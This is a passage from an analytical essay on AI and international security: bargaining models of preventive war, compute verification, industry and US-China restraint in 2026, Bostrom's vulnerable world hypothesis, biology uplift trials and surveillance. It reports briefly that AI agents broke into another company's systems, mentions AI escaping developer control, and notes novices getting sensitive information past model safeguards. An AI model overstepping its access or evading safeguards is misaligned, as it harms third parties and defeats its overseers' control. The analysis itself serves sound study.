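In the slow bargain, the rising state must hand over 96 per cent of the first period's benefits to keep its rival from attacking, then 92 per cent, and so on down to 60 per cent in the tenth. After that it can cut the share to 20 per cent. It has to give up the most while it is weakest because its rival has so little reason to trust its promises about later periods.

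All these figures assume that the rising state later concedes only the minimum needed to avoid a war. Under Powell's condition, the declining state could instead get everything above what its rival could win by fighting. The best peace after a sudden fall of 0.4 is then worth 0.46. The declining state still does better by fighting, but a sudden fall of up to about 0.24 no longer prevents a deal. How fast power can shift before a deal fails thus depends on how the states expect to share the surplus, although a slow enough shift allows a deal under either assumption.

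Patience sustained the contractors' agreement, but here it makes war more attractive, because a government that cares more about the future is more concerned about losing its position. With a discount factor of 0.5, the declining state would be exactly indifferent between war and peace even with a sudden fall of 0.4, since the good first period would carry half the total weight.

Fearon notes that a rising state may want to give away or limit the source of its new strength, because doing so can prevent an attack. In the balance-of-power diplomacy of the past, a state that gained territory was sometimes willing to let its rivals gain some too. Larger losses from war also make an attack less attractive. If the declining state's losses from fighting were 0.7 instead of 0.1, war would be worth nothing to it, and any peace would be at least as good. Nuclear weapons probably put the great powers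 in that position for now. A new technology would bring the problem back only if it threatened those weapons or offered a form of attack with much smaller losses for the attacker, such as sabotage.

### What a lead in AI might confer

No country has yet gained a lead in AI that could decide a war, and the belief that one might rests on the argument that AI could speed up research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. It estimates that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human research effort, which grows by less than 5 per cent a year. Once AI contributes about as much as people do, their combined research effort would grow at roughly the AI rate.

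The paper describes the last hundred years as if they had happened ten times faster. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of a bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. At that pace, a one-year lead would give a country as much advantage as a ten-year lead once did, roughly the gap between the air forces of 1935 and 1945.

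Governments would not speed up to match, because people would still need to sleep, read and argue, and legislatures would still meet on their usual schedules. In the bargaining model, a "period" is the time two states need to strike a deal and begin to carry it out. If treaties still take years while a decade's worth of weapons arrives in one year, a shift in power that once spanned ten periods may fit into one.

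The forecast may be wrong, and even if it is right, the acceleration would be uneven. The paper predicts that progress will be fastest in mathematics and computing and slower wherever research depends on long or expensive experiments. Weapons also have to be tested and manufactured, so a country could be years ahead in software and still have to wait for its shipyards to build ships.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It concludes that both, especially the commitment problem, add significantly to the risk of a pre-emptive war. A rival would start such a war only if it expected the lead to be decisive, saw it coming in time, and could stop it by means less ruinous than losing. These are conjectures about a situation that has never arisen.

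The trade in advanced chips resembles the Finnish islands more closely. Chips are valuable in themselves, and they also add to the buyer's later power. Fearon found that bargaining over such things need not end in war as long as small concessions change power only slightly. Powell adds that under more realistic assumptions about the cost of war, even a sudden jump in power has to be fairly large to cause one. So if more chips improve AI gradually, rivals can bargain over them as they do over tariffs. The trade would be much more dangerous if one more shipment could take the buyer past a threshold where its power increased sharply.

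### What inspectors could check

In Fearon's model, preventive war happens even though both states know exactly how strong the other is and will become, so openness alone is not enough to prevent it. Inspectors who only confirmed that a rival was about to pull ahead would not remove the motive to attack, and might strengthen it. They help only if they can enforce a limit on the shift in power.

Rivals can monitor each other's missiles because missiles are large, need test flights and sit in silos that satellites can photograph. Compute, the specialised chips on which companies train and run their models, is the part of AI most like missiles in this respect. The largest training runs need tens of thousands of these chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count them at the factory and track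 them to the data centre.

Counting chips does not reveal what they are used for. The same machines can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one, and their owners will not want foreign inspectors to look closely enough to tell which. Trained models are even harder to control. A model is a file, and an inspector who watches someone delete it cannot know whether another copy exists. Research is the least visible, since a better training method may consist of a few pages of mathematics and the people who understand them.

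The published proposals therefore start from the chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of checks on AI development and deployment that use thousands of advanced chips. Some rely on security features inside the chips, others on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and others on people, including whistleblowers. The authors think states could eventually verify compliance this way, but warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, proposing that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the size of training runs and prohibit some kinds of research.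 The institute believes its scheme could work with today's technology, but concedes that new methods of developing AI could weaken it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls roughly threefold every year. After three years at that rate, a run just below a fixed cap on computation could achieve what would have taken 27 times as much computation when the cap was set. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap, and each time the forbidden activity would become smaller and easier to hide. The opportunity for an agreement based on counting chips may therefore gradually disappear, much as the growing stocks of uranium and plutonium made the Baruch Plan harder to carry out. Cryptographic proofs of what a chip has computed, discussed in a later section, might slow this process.

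### How restraint fared in 2026

AI companies face a non-military version of the same problem. A company that slows down has to trust its competitors not to use the time to overtake it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safety measures were not good enough. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy therefore does not require a pause in a close race, when pausing would hurt a company most.

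A leading company can stop work in the middle of a race when its own systems cause trouble. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suspended part of its training for two weeks in August after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In September, after further incidents, it paused training of its most capable models. But OpenAI decided on both pauses alone, for its own reasons, and could end them when it chose.

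Proposals for joint restraint followed, including an open letter in July, *Pacing the Frontier*, and a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment. It was the easiest of the three measures for a company to adopt alone, since letting in evaluators does not give rivals the lead.

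On 29 September, Donald Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it has no legal force. Auditors may still help the companies trust one another, though a company that leaves faces no penalty beyond embarrassment.

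Governments talked to each other more in 2026 than in previous years. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports on the September summit in Washington, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that the two sides planned to hold the dialogue by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who described the agenda on 10 November, as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. They would also set up a direct line to warn each other of serious incidents.

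Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Trump has rejected global AI rules, while Xi has urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Their dispute over American restrictions on advanced chips remained unresolved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

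A phone line for reporting incidents helps with Fearon's first cause of war, private information. An AI system that escaped its developers' control might look to the other side like a deliberate attack, and a call could prevent a disastrous mistake. The line does not address the commitment problem. Bessent's agenda contains no cap on training and no inspections, and a foreign government would find it hard to tell whether an officer had weighed a decision or merely approved the software's recommendation.

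The American position fits the model. A rising state has reason to limit its own strength only if it fears that a rival will otherwise attack, and the United States can count on its nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The year's record shows that rivals can agree on warnings and testing methods while power may be shifting, but nobody knows yet whether they could agree on a limit.

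### Is AI the hardest case yet?

Dasdan (2025) claims in a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, that transformative AI will be far harder to govern than nuclear weapons or the climate. He lists five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy: several actors decide independently, each one's defection harms the others, each does better by defecting whatever the others do, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, and enforcement is difficult.

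To compare cases, Dasdan rates each condition as low, medium, high or extreme, and assigns these ratings the values 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. His "Tragedy Index" is the geometric mean of the five values (the fifth root of their product). AI rates high on the first two conditions and extreme on the other three, for an index of 3,981. Nuclear rivalry, climate change and bank runs each score 1,000.

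The difference between AI and the other three cases is a factor of four, although Dasdan describes it as orders of magnitude. Even that factor depends on the scale, and he admits that the choice of powers of ten is somewhat arbitrary. If the four ratings counted as 1, 2, 3 and 4, AI would average 3.6 and the other three cases 3.0.

The order of the cases is more reliable than the size of the gap between them. If the five conditions didn't count equally, only very uneven weights could put another case ahead of AI. No weights could put climate change ahead, because AI rates at least as high on every condition. Nuclear rivalry rates higher than AI only on the harm that one actor's defection does to others. For nuclear rivalry to overtake AI, that condition would need more than four times the weight of each of the other conditions on which the two cases differ. Bank runs would need a similarly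 large weight on the number of actors.

Three of Dasdan's ratings for AI could each reasonably be one step lower, and lowering all three would reduce the index to 1,000 and tie AI with nuclear weapons. He gives AI the same rating for number of actors as he would give hundreds of nations and countless firms, although only a few companies compete at the frontier. He rates the consequences of falling behind as extreme because a lead might be permanent, yet he argues elsewhere in the paper that rivals may copy, steal or rediscover whatever the leader has. He rates enforcement as structurally impossible, but suggests that control over compute could make verification partly possible.

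The lead is even smaller for today's AI competition. Dasdan puts its index at about 1,000 in a note, but his formula gives 1,585 for the ratings he lists. Lowering the enforcement rating by one step would bring the result to exactly 1,000.

The scale is also somewhat circular. Dasdan uses AI itself as the example of an "extreme" case for two of the conditions, how much a party loses by restraint and how hard enforcement is, and no other case in his comparison reaches that rating. The theorem behind the index has a similar flaw. It states that cooperation fails when parties gain by defecting and structural barriers prevent enforcement, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

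Bank runs are the best test of whether the index measures difficulty. They score as high as nuclear rivalry, but governments largely ended them for ordinary depositors by insuring deposits, as Dasdan himself says. It is also unclear whether bank runs meet his conditions, because defection is not always the better choice. A depositor has good reason to withdraw when others are running but little reason when they are not.

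Dasdan's separate comparison with earlier arms control is more useful than the index. Uranium enrichment needs large plants and leaves physical traces, and the economic incentive to build a bomb is weak. The same AI research could bring both profit and military strength, and leading in AI brings prestige instead of disgrace. These are good reasons to expect an AI treaty to be difficult, but they do not establish that it is four times as difficult as a nuclear one, or impossible.

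### If AI spreads slowly

Much of the danger in this section depends on power shifting fast, and many people doubt that AI will cause this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold over decades. In their view, a new capability changes little until people have built products around it and organisations have learned to use them, and organisations in dangerous fields adopt new tools slowly for good reason. Electricity took a long time to transform factories because owners first had to redesign them.

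Leads may also be short. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with far fewer resources than its American rivals, matched some of their best reasoning models in early 2025. Dasdan takes this as proof that nobody can be sure of winning, which he thinks makes the race more volatile. DeepSeek's success also suggests that being ahead is worth less than the racers believe. If a competitor can catch up within months, a lead shifts the balance of power only a little at a time, as in the example where the chance of winning falls by 0.04 a period and a bargain survives. But any agreement would then have to include more competitors.

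The war in Ukraine offers evidence for both views. Dasdan reports that each side went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. Countries already at war are a poor test of whether states can restrain themselves, which is how he presents the case. The increase is better evidence that armies under pressure can adopt a new technology much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals or banks to. But both armies did so, and neither kept the advantage to itself.

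A gradual spread would make the commitment problem manageable, provided governments expected it to be gradual. States act on forecasts, as German leaders did in 1914 when they considered the Russian army they thought they would face a few years later. A government that wrongly believed its rival was about to gain a decisive lead in AI would have the same motive to act as one that was right.

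## Weapons that small groups could make

Governments can bargain with each other, though imperfectly, because each has a population, an economy and a capital city to lose. A lone attacker may have none of these and may not expect to survive. This has mattered less than it could have because the most destructive weapons have required the resources of a state. Only states are known to have had nuclear weapons.

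### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. In Bostrom's scenario, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. (In reality, a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium.) Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government banned nuclear physics, the students it threw out would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might seize every battery and pane of glass they could find, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possession. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, and in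 his pessimistic one society collapses until nobody can make a bomb any more.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

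That condition has three parts. First, states cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from committing a terrible crime. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people and states have a wide range of motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

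He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output for over a decade. Both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic together killed less than half that share of the population. He deliberately set the threshold below extinction, at a disaster bad enough that even people who distrust surveillance or world government might accept them to prevent it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

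He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Example | How the damage comes about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear weapons | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it |
| 2a | A safe first strike | Powerful states gain by using a devastating weapon first |
| 2b | A much worse global warming | A great many people each gain by doing slight harm, and the harm adds up |
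| 0 | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Everyone would agree to go ahead, because nobody has noticed the danger |

Type 1 is the only type that depends on someone wanting the disaster. Arms races between states belong to type 2a. Type 0 disasters are mistakes that perfectly coordinated parties would also make, so type 0 is not a coordination problem. American scientists made a smaller mistake of this kind in 1954, when they expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatons and it yielded 15.

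Whether a weapon is too easy to make depends on how much damage it can do. If five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear bomb in a year, terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

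### How the risk grows with numbers

Suppose a million people could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that all of them refrain is 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times, which is about 37 per cent. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is therefore about 63 per cent.

| People with the capability | Each person's yearly chance | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
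|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 1% |

Making everyone ten times less likely to attack would make the expected time before an attack about ten times as long. Limiting the capability to a thousand people would make it a thousand times as long. Persuasion would work just as well if it made people a thousand times less willing to attack, because the risk depends only on the number of people able to attack multiplied by how likely each is to do so. But governments have never made a whole population a thousand times less violent, while they have some experience of keeping dangerous materials away from almost everyone.

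The figures hold only if people act independently and each person's chance of attacking stays the same from year to year. Real attackers join groups and imitate one another. If the million people belonged to groups of ten that always acted together, the yearly risk would be 9.5 per cent instead of 63 per cent. A first attack might inspire others, or frighten governments into a crackdown that prevents them. The one-in-a-million figure could also be the chance that a given person is someone who would attack, rather than the chance that they attack in a given year. Then 63 per cent is the chance that a million people include at least one such person, whom screening could in principle find.

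Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and could not be deterred, but this is a guess. He estimates that changing the motives of half of these people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would reduce the danger by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. It might take one, a hundred or a hundred thousand, and he treats each factor of ten as roughly equally likely. If 8,000 people would act, or one in a million of the world's population, they are enough for any technology that needs between one and 8,000 attackers, a range of 3.9 factors of ten. With half as many people the range is 3.6, which is about 8 per cent smaller.

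The more groups that are able to release something dangerous, the more likely it is that one of them will, even if they all mean well. If twenty laboratories each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous result is safe to publish, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is about 64 per cent. Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse.

### Why a treaty would not reach the attackers

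The threat of a price war deterred the two contractors from cheating, but someone who expects to die in an attack has no reason to fear later retaliation. The attackers may also be unknown until they act, and they would never sign a treaty because they want what it is meant to prevent.

Nearly everyone outside these groups already agrees that such weapons should not be used. The remaining coordination problem is between states, each of which would have to stop its own citizens. Even if each of 190 states had a 99 per cent chance of preventing every attack from its territory in a given year, the chance that all of them succeeded would be only about 15 per cent. Yet each state pays for its own policing and its citizens give up some privacy, while most of the benefit goes to foreigners.

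The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived with a few nuclear powers outside it. A treaty against a weapon that one person could use to kill billions would have to cover every country to work. Bostrom argues that other states would have grounds to complain even about a well-governed country that declined to monitor its citizens out of respect for their privacy.

### Has AI widened access?

No such weapon exists, so this is conjecture. But researchers have tested one relevant question, whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory biology. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. It was unclear whether a novice could turn such answers into practical skill.

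*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet and leading AI models, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group had produced each result.

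On the study's main measure, four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Participants with AI also tended to get further before failing. When the researchers later pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

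The trial was too small to settle whether AI helped, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. With the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction. Their forecasts were also much too high, at 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it.

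Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them. The AI users also became somewhat less confident in the models as the weeks passed, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped. The organisers provided the laboratory and materials, so the participants avoided obstacles that a real attacker would face. But they had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

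AI helps novices much more with work they can do on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with time limits as long as 13 hours. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores, though the experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them. About nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

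The need for hands-on laboratory skill may not protect the public indefinitely. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on computer-based biology tasks, found that leading models match or exceed human experts. In a separate laboratory test, a model wrote and ran instructions that made a robot carry out a DNA procedure. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this, but they could check it on only one task and had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

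AI companies run similar trials to decide how closely to guard their models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no significant benefit in a 2024 trial with 30 experts, and no evidence of one in a laboratory trial with eight people. But in a later trial, Claude Opus 4 improved results about 2.5-fold and Claude Sonnet 4 about 1.7-fold. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's findings on novices contributed to its decision to place Opus 4 under a stricter safety level.

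In November 2026, another developer reported a more reassuring result. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial, without laboratory work, that compared the help novices got from its Beam model with the help they got from Kimi K3, an existing model. Reflection concludes that neither offers novices material assistance, but it acknowledges that the sample was small and included a significant outlier. These limits are a reason to suspend judgment about both models. Comparing each new model with those already available can also miss cumulative increases, since ten successive releases could each add a little help and together add a great deal.

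These trials measure how much AI multiplies people's performance, not how many people could make such a weapon. If a thousand people could make one and AI raised that number 1.4-fold, the yearly risk in the earlier calculation would rise from 0.10 to 0.14 per cent. The number would have to rise a thousandfold for the risk to reach 63 per cent. The models of mid-2025 probably caused nowhere near that large an increase among novices. There is much less evidence about newer models and about people with some training.

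### Slowing some technologies and speeding up others

Bostrom rejects a halt to all technological development as unrealistic and, if permanent, a catastrophe in itself. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For example, funders might support disease monitoring and better air filters, and avoid research that makes uranium easier to enrich. Laboratories could order DNA from a few closely monitored suppliers instead of owning the machines that make it. Developing protective technologies first helps even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented.

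In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen points out that this remedy is itself a collective action problem. Safety is close to a public good, so markets supply too little of it. Nielsen considers taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, perhaps including an "AI danger tax". He acknowledges that future harms complicate the idea, and a tax on a catastrophe that has never happened would be hard to set.

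*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments would regulate dangerous research badly. A regulator that cannot tell dangerous research from protective research will delay both. Rules also mainly restrict people who are willing to follow them. A ban on a cheaper method of enriching uranium might stop General Electric from using it to fuel power stations without stopping North Korea from using it to make bombs.

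### Could defences keep up?

The essay's main objection to Bostrom is that technology also supplies antidotes. Cheap, effective vaccines and better protective equipment would blunt a biological attack without surveillance. If every dangerous invention has an antidote, broader research makes it more likely that the antidote comes in time. For example, an urn might hold ten balls, including a black ball that represents a dangerous invention and another that represents its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes first half the time, but if they draw five at once, it comes before or together with the black ball 72 per cent of the time.

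But a vaccine protects people only if they receive it, and manufacturers may need to make billions of doses before an attacker succeeds even once. The essay also assumes that a world with every possible technology would be safe, which is a large part of the dispute. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) thinks people will probably discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions for causing a catastrophe. He suspects that no defence would work against some of them, in which case the only protection would be never to develop the science that leads to them.

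How dangerous a technology is depends on what else a society has. Nielsen notes that fire is much less dangerous in a society with fire brigades and fire-resistant materials. In Bostrom's urn metaphor, each ball's danger is fixed, so a black one seems bound to turn up if people draw for long enough. Bostrom accepts that a later invention can end a vulnerability, and he suggests changes to the metaphor, such as balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour. With these changes, the urn still illustrates the hypothesis but no longer gives any reason to believe it.

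Experience cannot settle the question either. The hypothesis sets no date by which a catastrophic invention must appear, so no run of harmless inventions would refute it. Even after a thousand comparable inventions without a catastrophe, the risk from the next one could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Nielsen proposes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely to acquire any capability that makes the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under today's institutions. He believes people choose between the two largely on intuitions from their training. Physicists, unlike economists, have often seen simple rules produce shocking results.

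Some historical evidence supports the friendly view. Nielsen observes in his later essay that violence has declined over the past four centuries, even though science and technology gave individuals more power than ever before. One common explanation is that institutions and shared norms improved faster than weapons did. But most of those weapons could kill only a limited number of people at a time, so societies had many chances to learn from their failures.

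### Watching everyone

Bostrom thinks that if a dangerous technology is already widespread and has no antidote, the only general remedy is for states to stop attackers before they act, and for some form of global governance to make sure that every state does so. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around their neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 per cent of world income.

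A system for preventing attacks with these weapons would have to be almost perfect. Suppose 8,000 people each make one attempt and a single success is enough for disaster. Police who stop 99.9 per cent of the attempts would miss eight. To keep the chance of any success below 1 per cent, they could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000.

False alarms would be a problem too. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. Keeping the number that low would require a system that wrongly picks out no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

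Bostrom also doubts that governments could wait to act until they saw the danger. A surveillance system would take years to build, and international agreements can take decades, but the warning might come only hours or days before the first attack. It could therefore be too late for a solution before most people knew there was a problem. One answer is to build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since anyone willing to use the system for oppression would only have to switch it on.

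*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a global surveillance state could easily be worse than the dangers it was meant to prevent. States and empires have caused the disasters that come closest to Bostrom's threshold, and the Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population. A global surveillance state would have to crush dissent to survive, and it would have a motive to suppress any invention that threatened its power and to develop the most dangerous weapons for itself. It might also choose not to solve coordination problems even if it had the power to, just as many existing states choose not to stop subsidising fossil fuels within their own borders.

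This is a strong case against assuming that a world government would use its power well. The prediction that it would commit repeated massacres is weaker, because it is based on regimes that had foreign enemies, and a world government would have none. Bostrom concedes much of the danger, including that such a government might become impossible to remove. He replies that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a much worse one built in a panic, and he does not claim that surveillance would be desirable all things considered.

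Nielsen asks whether people could design surveillance that detects catastrophic threats while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as they have now. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", though he means very strong safeguards rather than a mathematical proof. Most existing systems have developed with little outside oversight, so he thinks there is plenty of room for improvement. One possible safeguard, which Bostrom mentions, is requiring permission from several independent parties before anyone can use the system. These are still design goals, and nobody has shown that one system could meet them all.

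Both sides accept some smaller measures. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, tracking key materials and equipment, and stricter rules on whom biotechnology suppliers sell to. The *Enlightenment Values* essay grants that moderate international policing of the riskiest technologies could bring some easy gains. Such measures are most useful early. Bostrom expects that it would take several years before an average person could use some dangerous technologies without specialised equipment and training. During those years, the people with the capability might number in the thousands, and their employers would know who they were. AI that made up for missing training would shorten that period.

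## Rulers who can no longer be removed

A government able to stop every would-be attacker could also stop anyone who tried to overthrow it. Removing a bad ruler is a coordination problem. A dictator can't imprison a whole population, and he depends on officials to pass on his orders and on soldiers to carry them out. If enough of these people refused to obey on the same day, he would fall. But each person has a reason to leave it to others, because anyone who refuses alone goes to prison, and if the others succeed, even those who stayed at home get a better government.

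### Why some revolts spread and others stop

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before that person joins. Suppose ten people in a square have thresholds from 0 to 9. The person with threshold 0 starts protesting alone. The person with threshold 1 sees one protester and joins, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten are protesting. Now suppose the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead. The first person protests and nobody joins, even though the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

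Granovetter's own example has a hundred people and the same outcome. He concludes that inferring what people want from what a crowd does is risky. A newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in one square and a lone troublemaker in the other, although the two crowds are almost identical. If ten people each had a threshold of 1, all of them would be eager to revolt, but none would start because each would be waiting for someone else to go first.

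Real crowds are probably less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group. If people sometimes act before they have seen enough others do so, the crowd may keep growing where it would otherwise have stopped.

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) adds that people hide their opinions. Pretending to support a government one hates is always unpleasant, but openly supporting the opposition becomes more rewarding as it grows, so most people pretend while it looks weak. As a result, nobody, including the ruler, knows how close a revolt is. In September 1977 a CIA study concluded that the Shah of Iran's position was very secure, but 16 months later he had fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978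 that it would succeed. That December his aides were still looking for a country that would take him in once his French visa expired.

Kuran also gives people different weights, since a lieutenant in the capital matters more than a peasant in a remote region. Suppose the people in the square with thresholds 7, 8 and 9 are soldiers, and the ruler falls only if they join. If he replaces them with machines that never join, seven people still protest but he stays in power. Once people expect this, fewer will come out. The ruler could also use surveillance to identify the people a protest depends on. If he arrested the person with threshold 4 beforehand, the protest would stop at four people.

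A ruler who knew more about what people privately think might also become milder, because he could drop the policies they hate most before anyone protested. His subjects would then live better, but they would be no more able to remove him.

### What has ended regimes so far

Rulers die, and their successors often want something different. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) contrasts this with an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that without ageing the average dictator would have held power only about four years longer. Medicine might one day stop ageing. A ruler could also leave power to an AI system that shared his aims and did not age.

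Many rulers fall because their own forces desert them, as the Tsar's did in Petrograd in 1917. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that even dictators need a coalition of supporters, who can abandon them. An army and police force of drones and robots built to obey one person would remove that need. Some rebels have won even though the government's supporters stayed loyal, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this would become implausible once the regime was strong enough compared with its population.

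Governments also need people to work. Strikes by Iranian oil workers in late 1978 cut off much of the Shah's income. If machines did the work, a strike would do a government little harm. People could lose influence this way without anyone seizing power, as the next section describes.

Foreigners have ended many other regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, until Germany lost the war. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime by example. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. AI would not remove foreign pressure directly, but it might do so indirectly by helping one country dominate the rest or by leading to a world government.

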